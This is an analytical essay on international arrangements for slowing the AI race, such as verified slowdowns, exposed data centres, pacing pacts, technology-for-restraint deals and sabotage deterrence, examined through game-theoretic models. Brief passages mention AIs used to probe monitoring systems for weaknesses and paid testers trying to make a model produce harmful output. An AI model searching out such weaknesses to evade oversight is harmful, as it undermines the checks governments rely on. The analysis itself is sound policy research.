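Plan A guards against the overhang with "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where the other can easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If the deal collapses, both countries lose most of the compute they have added and are left with reserves in roughly the same proportions as before.

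Plan A puts the data centres in these locations partly to avoid a battle over them. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the equipment before leaving. If the sites were far from the rival, one side might seize and hold them, or both might decide that destroying them was not worth it.

Davidson has doubts about this. Detection might be too slow, since a delay of several days could let a cheating country finish, or at least copy its new model weights and methods to another site. A country could also use millions of capable AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system.

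Destroying the compute might also take too long. A country that planned to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and prepare troops to protect its data centres. A third power would make the arrangement even harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe by itself, and each would have to trust the other to help.

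Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation discourages a country from launching a nuclear attack. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. China would also come out relatively weaker, because in 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States but reserves only a tenth the size. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and AI-run industry, which could by then make up most of the economy, because a cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly.

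Gan's payoffs help show when the threat to destroy the data centres would be credible. If a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 1.0 to the victim, so the victim would carry out the threat only if the aftermath was worth more than that. If compute growth raised the chance of catastrophe to 70%, racing would be worth only 0.1, and the victim could accept much heavier economic losses to prevent a race. The threat's credibility therefore depends on governments continuing to believe that a fast race would probably be disastrous, even after leadership changes and years in which nothing goes wrong.

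Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation of the agreement. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy. The scheme also requires the kind of reliably safe AI that the pause is supposed to give researchers time to develop.

### How likely a breakdown is

A member of the Plan A team estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or deteriorating significantly within its first ten years. Another member estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the participants or comes close enough to force them to respond. Both are personal judgements by supporters of the plan, so they are unlikely to be biased towards pessimism.

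A 50% chance of breakdown over ten years is about 7% a year if the yearly chance is constant. The deal would then have a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 13% chance of lasting thirty. The chance of avoiding both a breakdown and a successful covert project for ten years would be 40% if the two risks are independent. The yearly risk could fall as the countries get used to cooperating, or rise as growing compute leaves them less time to respond.

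The Plan A team argues against a complete halt because it thinks even a well-implemented one would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, according to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario as citing the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. Thirty years would still be three times as long as Plan A needs. But rivals verifying limits on AI would have less time to respond each year, which was not a problem with missiles.

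A deal could also fail because the balance of power shifts. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would appeal to China because it offers access to American methods and time to catch up, and that these same benefits would make it unacceptable to the United States. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Both governments could fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about whether China should be allowed to catch up.

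### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. Without new compute there would be much less of an overhang. In Gan's model, the ban would also stop the response window from shrinking, because a secret project started in the third year would have no more compute than one started in the first. But better methods would still speed up a secret project, so the window could shrink anyway.

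The Plan A team prefers to grow compute, which is easier to guard than new methods and helps developers bear the safety tax. Growing compute also lets the world sooner build AI that can help with safety research. A member of the team argues that five years spent this way could reduce the risk more than ten years with less capable AI.

The same person gives a 95% chance of a great future if Plan A runs for ten years as the scenario describes, 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies only on harsh compute limits, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% assumes the deal holds, so it doesn't address Davidson's objection. Supporters of limiting compute also expect it to last longer. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, they guess that heavy compute restrictions alone could gain 15–30 years in many scenarios.

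Davidson accepts that growing compute may be safer as long as the deal holds. If methods improve instead, Davidson suggests that developers could limit leaks by favouring methods that work only at very large scale, or by designing them for special chips that covert projects would not have. Davidson still leans towards freezing hardware first because that decision is easier to reverse. If AI built with the new methods proved too hard to make safe, countries could resume building data centres. If they built the data centres first and then found they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy some of their most valuable property.

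The team's own estimates give some support to this order, since the team considers a breakdown more than twice as likely as a successful covert project, and growing compute makes a breakdown worse. But the 20% estimate for a successful covert project assumes that Plan A is holding back new methods. Davidson's alternative would let those methods improve, which would raise the risk from covert projects.

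## Which quantities change the answer most

The dispute over freezing hardware and the choice among other arrangements both depend on a few numbers that nobody knows well. Models of races and agreements can help identify which numbers matter most, though they measure different outcomes. Some give a probability of catastrophe, while others show how long an agreement can last or whether restraint is possible at all.

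| Quantity | Effect of an increase | Best available number | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the safety tax | More danger, and a longer agreement needed | No measurement; expert views imply anything from a few per cent to infinity | Yes, on the direction |
| Speed of safety progress | Less danger and easier restraint | Making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk of a three-company race from 75% to 66% | On the direction, but not on whether it can end racing |
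| Cost of monitoring | Shorter agreements, or none | Halving it extends an agreement from month 18.9 to 31.8, and doubling it rules one out | Only one model puts a price on it |
| Closeness of rivals | More danger and less time to respond | A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 | Mostly, except where luck decides the race or safety costs little performance |
| Number of builders | More danger | 53% risk with two companies, 75% with three, 81% with four or five | Mostly, though experiments with AI players found no steady rise in unsafe choices |
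| Enmity | More danger | Halving it can lower the risk from 67% to 42% | Yes |
| Perceived risk of catastrophe | More restraint, up to a point | In one example, pacing becomes possible above 5% a year and racing stops being stable above 10% | No |
| Visibility of internal capabilities | Easier pacing, but sometimes a more reckless race | At a hazard of 6% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to 10.5 months | No |

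The figures for safety progress and the number of builders come from Gan's model of competing companies, and those for monitoring and closeness come from Gan's model of two countries. The enmity figure comes from Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the last two figures are based on Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The cost of monitoring, the closeness of rivals and the perceived risk most affect whether an agreement is possible, because an unfavourable value of any one can rule it out. The safety tax most affects how much time the agreement must provide.

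### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

In Gan's main example, two countries agree to a 36-month pause, but the monitoring needed to deter cheating stops being worth its cost at month 18.9. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader expects 45% of control after a race, not 50% | 25.7 |
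| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| No change | 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to restart development | 14.8 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months, not 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
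| The follower owes 61% of its initial progress to copying, not 81% | 8.0 |
| The leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| The follower owes 41% of its initial progress to copying | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Some of the largest effects come from inputs that nobody has measured. If the leader expects 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the agreement ends eight months sooner, because the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The length of full-speed development, which forecasters often debate, barely changes when the agreement ends, but it changes how much a pause helps. After a completed 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10.3% if development would take 36 months and 2.3% if it would take 18.

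Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the table of payoffs raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each percentage point off that risk adds about two months. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

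A follower that relies on copying slows down as it catches up, while one with its own compute doesn't. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with such a follower possible, at least at the start. If the two countries are also equal in capability, whether an agreement can work, and for how long, depends on how large a lead a cheat needs to win. An agreement can never start if six months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, but it can last until month 12.4 if the cheat needs 12 months' worth, and until month 22.8 if it needs 18.

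Gan keeps the cost of monitoring constant, which is probably too optimistic when compute is growing. If the world's compute grew a hundredfold, the covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario would use 0.0025% of the total instead of 0.25%, and inspectors would have to account for almost every chip to find it.

### Fear of catastrophe can help or hurt

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. They conclude that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest if that state thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough.

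Suppose two equal states believe that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A state that races while its rival pauses will win unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If both pause, each expects 0.5. Pausing together is therefore better than racing alone if *C* is above 2.3. If a loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1.3. If a loss is worth 0 but the states believe the risk is 5%, the threshold rises from 2.3 to 9. This simplification leaves out their uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Trust still matters, because a state that pauses while an equal rival races loses the contest without removing the danger.

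Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Polls are weak evidence of what governments believe, and polls that ask different questions cannot establish a trend.

In Gan's model of two countries, a government can also fear a race too much to deter cheating. The agreement depends on each side's threat to restart development if the other cheats. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, its value under Gan's payoffs is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth more than that as long as there is any chance of survival, so a country that cheats can expect the other to keep waiting.

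The 80% is the risk of a race in Gan's own simulation. If governments believed the simulated risks, the threat would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement would be worth its cost only from then until month 10.4. If the risk of full-speed development were 25% instead of 75%, the threat would be credible at once, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would fail almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 5.3 months. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend on governments holding beliefs between these extremes. A threat to destroy data centres, by contrast, becomes more credible as a race looks more dangerous.

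### How fast safety improves

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Patience matters only if the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, riskier years.

Even very fast safety progress does not guarantee restraint. If the hazard is the same however far capability is ahead of safety, the hazard needed to rule out stable racing falls towards zero as safety research approaches full speed. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium. With the profit and discount rates used earlier, and safety research at half of full speed, it does so if each year of capability's lead over safety adds less than about 7.4 percentage points to the yearly hazard. As safety research approaches full speed, that cutoff falls only to 4 points, because racing firms then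 stay so close to the safety level that they face little hazard for many years.

Competing companies may also use better safety methods to go faster. In Gan's model of three companies, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if they kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the speedup cancels 26–34% of the benefit. Under a common speed rule, the risk is 5.8% if companies devote 5% of their compute to safety and 4.1% if they devote 25%, so the rule lowers the risk far more than the extra safety compute does.

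The productivity of safety research also determines whether a government can promise both low risk and a short delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a limit on the monthly hazard combined with a maximum delay of 12 months. Safety knowledge has to cut the hazard 57-fold by the end of development, which takes almost six halvings. At the assumed productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. Development may take at most 30 months, so the government can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard, so the government would have to make the promises without knowing whether it could keep them.

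### Cheap compute and help for laggards

Governments can change the price of compute through subsidies, taxes or shared data centres. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how this affects safety when developers divide their compute between performance and safety. For each developer,

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ,

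performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β, the exponents on safety compute and performance compute, are both one half. If a developer quadruples both kinds of compute, its performance doubles. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41% if θ is 0.5, but fall by 29% if θ is 1.5. Among identical developers, cheaper compute improves safety only when θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example.

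Helping a weaker developer can backfire for a similar reason. When the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, a subsidy that brings the weaker developer closer to the leader makes both cut back on safety. The same subsidy does less harm if it goes to the leader, which can then put more into safety, although at the steepest trade-offs it is better to subsidize neither. When the trade-off is shallow and each developer can cause a disaster by itself, helping the weaker developer can be the better policy, because that developer then has less need to cut back on safety.

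Supporting the more careful developer isn't reliably good either. If the subsidy is modest, the developer's rival may respond by taking more risk than the careful developer can offset. A large enough subsidy to any one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete, but it also gives that developer enormous power. This result assumes that the prize for winning does not grow with performance. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. The finding about laggards is still plausible, since close races are also more dangerous in other race models.

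Cheap compute can also let more companies build AI. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so other companies might have room to enter. In Gan's model, adding a third company raises the risk by 22 percentage points. Adding a fourth raises it by only six points, because four companies already race as fast as they can.

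### Safety work done and months gained

A member of the Plan A team argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value. Making superintelligence safe might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, so a slowdown helps most if capable AI systems can do much of that work. The research also has to apply to the kinds of AI that people eventually build. A long pause before the invention of the transformer, for example, might have produced safety methods that were useless for today's models. Developers also need to be able to bear a large safety tax.

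This reasoning supports the claim that five well-used years could be worth more than ten. A badly run slowdown could even do harm if it used up political support and the leader's lead while compute accumulated. The argument depends on the assumption that AI systems capable of speeding up safety research are safe enough to trust with it. If they are not, letting capability grow early makes the danger arrive sooner.

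Under the estimates given earlier, the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude one and 95% with a well-run Plan A. Improving a crude slowdown to a well-run Plan A therefore adds 45 percentage points, more than the 30 gained by going from no slowdown to a crude one.

The choice of policy also depends heavily on which arrangement would last longer, because a well-run plan may be harder to carry out. Suppose a failed attempt at Plan A leaves the 20% chance there would have been without it. To beat a crude slowdown that is certain to last, Plan A then needs more than a 40% chance of going as described, since 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%. The team's estimates imply a chance of about 40% that such a deal avoids both a breakdown and a successful covert project for ten years. But if the crude slowdown also has only a 40% chance of lasting, its figure falls from 50% to 32%,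 and Plan A is clearly better.

Numerical judgements are useful for this kind of check because they make clear which beliefs an argument depends on, but they can't show that those beliefs are true. There has never been an international AI slowdown to test them against, and the person who gave Plan A 95% helped design it.

### What policy can change and what it can only learn

Governments can make monitoring cheaper by developing the equipment before they need it, and they can prepare to restart development quickly. In Gan's example, each month cut from the restart time extends the agreement by about four months. Governments can also reduce enmity by sharing the benefits of AI, and require companies to let outsiders see their internal progress.

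In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 29% if the United States pauses alone for as long as it can without China overtaking it. Better security can slow China's copying of American methods. Halving the rate of copying would allow a longer pause and lower the risk to 18%. Slowing China's own research by a quarter instead would lower the risk to 24%.

Governments could also dictate how companies use compute. AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use part of it for safety research. In Gan's simulations with both countries racing, the global risk falls from 80% to 57% when the leading country uses 25% of its compute for safety research, taking it from customer services. Limiting the leader's monthly hazard raises the global risk to 97%, because the limit slows the leader just when AI is most dangerous and lets the follower catch up.

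Governments cannot choose how steeply the safety tax rises with capability, how fast the hazard grows, or how large a lead is decisive. They can only fund research to find out, and the results could raise or lower the risk they perceive.

Knowing how productive safety research is could be valuable even if it did not make AI any safer. In Gan's scenario with limits on both hazard and delay, a regulator that must allow for productivity being nearly as low as is workable gives up 13% of the value customers would get from five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that productivity was as high as the level assumed in the scenario, it could meet both limits while giving up 4.1%.

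## Choosing an arrangement to fit the difficulty

Governments and companies will have to choose an arrangement before anyone has measured most of these quantities, but rough answers to four questions can still rule out many options.

1. Is the safety tax smaller than the leader's lead?
2. Can a builder establish that its own system is safe?
3. Can rivals check that too, or only inputs such as chips and training runs?
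4. How many could build the dangerous version, and how soon will there be more?

The tax and the lead are easiest to compare in months, and the tax has to include the time needed to confirm that a system is safe. If the tax is smaller than the lead, a careful leader can take the extra time without help. If it is larger, somebody else has to hold back for at least the difference.

A builder that cannot tell whether its own system is safe does not know when it has done enough safety work. Any estimate of the safety tax is then a guess, and an agreement with a fixed end date may end too soon. In that case, it is prudent to assume that the tax exceeds the lead.

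If rivals could check the safety of each other's systems, an agreement could allow safe systems and forbid dangerous ones. For now they can check only inputs, so an agreement has to restrict safe and dangerous systems alike. Rivals that could not check even the inputs would have to rely on threats, or on deals that each side benefits from keeping.

An agreement can work only if everyone who could finish a dangerous system before the first reliably safe one is ready either joins or is someone others can stop. Building gets cheaper every year, so a three-year agreement has to cover those who could build a dangerous system by its third year as well as those who could today.

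| Tax compared with the lead | What people can establish | Who could build the dangerous system in time | Arrangement to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | A builder knows that its own system is safe | A few companies | Shared safety methods and common standards, with safe systems used for defence |
| Somewhat larger | Companies can see each other's progress | A few companies that all fear a catastrophe | Companies pacing one another |
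| Larger | Each side can see large violations | A leader and one rival moderately far behind | Technology in exchange for restraint |
| Larger by up to several years | Governments can check inputs | Companies under two governments | A verified slowdown |
| Very large or unknown | Governments can check inputs | Many, or soon many | A halt with worldwide enforcement |
| Larger, and rivals refuse to negotiate | States can see each other's progress and disrupt it | A few states | Threatened sabotage |

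### Shared safety methods and defence by a careful leader

When the tax is small, developers can publish their safety methods and test results and agree on a standard that every system must meet before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. A standard is useful only if the people who set it can tell which methods work and somebody makes companies bear the costs that recur with every system.

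Cooperation of this kind can also speed up the race. Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would help companies share compute, data and designs, charge a fee for each deal, and spend it on alignment research. Each deal would bring powerful AI closer, so the fee would have to match the extra damage expected from the faster race. Kapelko shows that the scheme does harm if too much of the research it pays for also makes AI more capable. Much safety research has this side effect, as InstructGPT's training did.

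A careful leader can also use the rest of its lead for defence, provided its system is safe and it has enough time to put the defences in place. Scher and colleagues at MIRI raise the strongest objection to this in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect advanced AI to produce at least one technology that is cheap to attack with and too difficult to defend against.

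The leader's success would create a different problem, because whoever controlled its system might gain unrivalled economic and military power. The draft suggests that as few as one to ten people could have this control. Other states might then treat even a purely defensive project as an attempt to dominate them.

### Companies pacing one another

The call for pacing that rival executives supported in September came from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On the day it appeared, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

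*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, divides the proposal into three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and eventually other governments would join. The limits could be capability checkpoints. For instance, once a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment tests before training it further. Companies could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

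Companies can slow down together without a government only if there are few of them, each fears a catastrophe enough to prefer slowing down, and each can quickly see when another speeds up. American competition law is a further obstacle. Courts treat an agreement between competitors as illegal in itself if its only purpose is to restrict output, and Holland & Knight expect that no safety justification would save it. Courts are more lenient towards real joint projects and weigh their benefits against their harms. Companies therefore take less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each sets its own timetable, but they would then have no agreement to slow down.

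The legal risk became real six days after Amodei's essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that a slowdown would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies need not wait for one.

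A waiver would not bind anyone outside the group. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". If developers outside the group are three months behind, a pact among the leaders can safely delay development by only about three months.

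### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader may be able to persuade a rival to stop racing by sharing some of its technology. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that make discoveries at random. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits but might also be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research by either state can cause accidents that hurt both.

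Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. For example, if the leader has made 12 discoveries and the laggard has 10, the leader gives the laggard the 11th when it makes the 13th. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing technology with it. A leader that paid in instalments could stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

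The size of the gap can decide whether such a deal is possible. In an example where much depends on winning, both sides keep the deal when the gap is two discoveries. When the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. When it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear and keeps its discoveries to itself. However, if ordinary AI advances are worth little, a distant laggard may give up without any deal, and if they are worth a lot, there may be no gap at which both sides would keep one.

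The two sides do not need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager note that a laggard could cheat on a small scale without ruining the deal, and that large-scale cheating would probably show in its hiring and purchases. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also explain part of this, however, and critics say the civilian help has spread weapons technology.

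The main difficulty is that China, the laggard, would have to accept that the United States will get the decisive technology first, in return for a steady supply of older technology. The deal also removes the pressure on the leader to hurry but doesn't make it careful. The model doesn't include investment in safety, so a real agreement would need separate terms on how the leader uses the time. Real states would also struggle to tell whether a lead of several months corresponds to a gap of one discovery or three.

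### Threatened sabotage

States that can't agree on anything may still be able to deter each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each major power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatens them. The paper presents this as an analysis of incentives states already have, not a call for attacks. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

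*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the threats could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It considers the arrangement stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it, and notes that states could improve both abilities. MAIM also depends on outsiders recognising dangerous progress while there is still time to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the same assumption behind Yudkowsky's earlier call for a moratorium that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary.

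Critics doubt that deterrence through mutual sabotage would work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI has none of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Nobody has defined which level of progress would justify an attack, rivals see little of each other's work, and a victim may not know who sabotaged it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats limited visibility as the critical weakness, because a state that sees too little may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

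Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, so the useful work is making them less likely to cause a war. This is a good reason to agree on warning channels and clear limits, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage as the main plan, because deterrence has no natural end. A state that fears its rival's victory would also want to sabotage a reliably safe system, so nobody could use the time gained to finish one.

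### A verified slowdown or a halt

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation, would let AI progress continue under joint control, except during the pause between 2035 and 2040. It includes the public research, limits on new methods and exposed data centres described earlier. New training stops while the United States and China negotiate the details, then resumes in audited data centres. People hand control to AI systems only once they are confident the systems are safe.

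The plan can work only if both governments fear an uncontrolled race, monitoring is effective, and AI systems are safe enough to help with safety research. If it fails late, it leaves a large compute overhang. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that researchers who are free to publish might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controlling large data centres would not help. The reader would restrict advanced research to people with security clearance and have Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

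Others in the discussion answered that Plan A already tries to slow new methods, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy also wouldn't solve the problem if such a method appeared, because both governments would know it and each could use it without the other noticing.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence before AI could automate AI research. Besides the ceilings on training and chips described earlier, it would also ban research that would advance general AI or make the agreement harder to verify. Developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead an executive council. Its members would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, and could move from diplomacy and sanctions to stronger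 measures against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

The draft restricts research partly because steady progress would weaken its compute ceilings. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut compute needs about 7.2-fold, roughly two years of ordinary progress, and a different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

A halt needs far more political support than exists, as its proponents acknowledge. It could also end suddenly, because it leaves existing chips in place and a country that abandoned the agreement could start training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The proposal keeps both so that people can still use today's AI, and relies on monitoring and enforcement to guard against a quick restart.

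A halt is better if governments can sustain it and stronger AI would add more danger than help. Plan A is better if any deal will probably collapse within a decade or two and somewhat stronger AI could do much of the safety research before then.

### What would justify ending a halt

A halt would be hard to negotiate if it could never end, but useless if it ended too easily. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement that caps training compute could raise the cap in steps. Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of those Finke surveyed, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, specified conditions for ending the treaty once its purpose was fulfilled. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

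Finke grades possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether they have a successful precedent. The table gives the grades for the first three.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race on the day it ends |
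| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute the reason |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | A good record with weak AI reveals little about strong AI |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | States may never agree to create it |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody has agreed how to measure this |

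Only conditions based on progress in safety and preparation rate highly for tracking the risk. The draft agreement suggests conditions of this kind, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. It also mentions strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that would continue development cautiously.

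Such conditions need careful wording, because companies that want to resume development would work hard to satisfy them. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. A halt that depended only on the private test would have ended too early. A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but governments might reject its verdict if they weighed the dangers differently.

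Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. Finke would include this withdrawal clause only if a country outside the agreement might catch up.

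Governments could realistically sign the proposal, but its limits end if members disagree. That is reasonable if the safety tax is probably below seven years. If the tax is unknown, it would be safer for the limits to continue until members agree to relax them, even though fewer governments would accept this. Raising the ceiling in small steps helps in either case, because members can check at each step whether the safety methods still work on slightly stronger systems.

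### A 10% tax, a three-month lead and five builders

Suppose a dangerous system takes 12 months to build, and making it safe and confirming that it is safe adds 10%, or 1.2 months. A developer with a three-month lead would still be 1.8 months ahead after doing this work. It could therefore build safely without anyone's permission and without others slowing down.

The remaining danger comes from the other four builders. If each has a 20% chance of skipping the precautions, the chance that at least one does is 59%. If a common standard lowers each builder's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one skips them falls to 8%. The leader can make the standard easier to follow by publishing its safety research. If that research accounts for four fifths of the delay from taking precautions, the others face only the remaining fifth, about a week.

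Shared methods and an enforced standard therefore fit this case, and the leader can use its remaining 1.8 months to strengthen defences. A treaty to halt development would sacrifice far more than the problem requires. But this conclusion depends on how long it takes to confirm safety. If that took another six months, the total tax would be 7.2 months, more than twice the lead, and the leader would need its rivals to wait.

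### A twelve-month tax, two builders and visible compute

Suppose the two builders are the United States and China, the United States is six months ahead, and the tax (the extra time needed to make AI reliably safe) is 12 months. The United States could pause alone, but the draft agreement estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's more optimistic assumptions give 12 months, which would cover the tax with no margin.

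A mutual pause is more promising because both sides can see the compute. In Gan's main example, monitoring is worthwhile until month 18.9, so a 12-month pause would end almost seven months before then. But if each country needed two months to restart its own development after discovering a violation, the agreement would be worthwhile only until month 10.9, too early to finish the safety work. If China had as much compute as the United States, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. Before the pause begins, the two governments should therefore set up inspections and prepare to restart development quickly.

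The United States and China could probably pause for one year without other members, but not for three. According to the draft agreement, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced the limits elsewhere. The United States could also share older technology to give China a reason to sign, as in Stafford and Trager's model.

A verified slowdown suits this case, backed by the threat of sanctions or sabotage against cheating. The builders can verify that training has stopped, but not that the next systems will be safe, so they should agree at the start on the evidence they need before resuming. If they don't have it by month 12, they should use the spare months to extend the slowdown.

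### An unknown tax and twenty builders

Here nobody knows how long the safety work will take or how to confirm that it is finished. An agreement among the developers would have no natural end date, and all twenty would have to keep it. If each has a 1% chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that all twenty keep it is 82% for one year and 37% for five. For the agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting five years, each developer's yearly chance of breaking it would have to be about 0.1%. Few companies could promise to be that reliable, since they may change owners or run out of money.

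It would not be enough for all twenty developers to keep their promise, either. If the cost of building falls to a third of its level each year and the number of capable builders grows in proportion, there will be 60 builders after one year and 180 after two. The newcomers will have made no promise, and their chance of winning will improve the more faithfully the original developers hold back.

Developers also lack the power to stop outsiders. They can't inspect a company without its consent, block its chip purchases or punish it for continuing, and competition law may even forbid them to agree on a pace among themselves. Governments can do these things, but the United States and China would need other countries to apply the same rules, or developers could move to wherever the rules were weakest.

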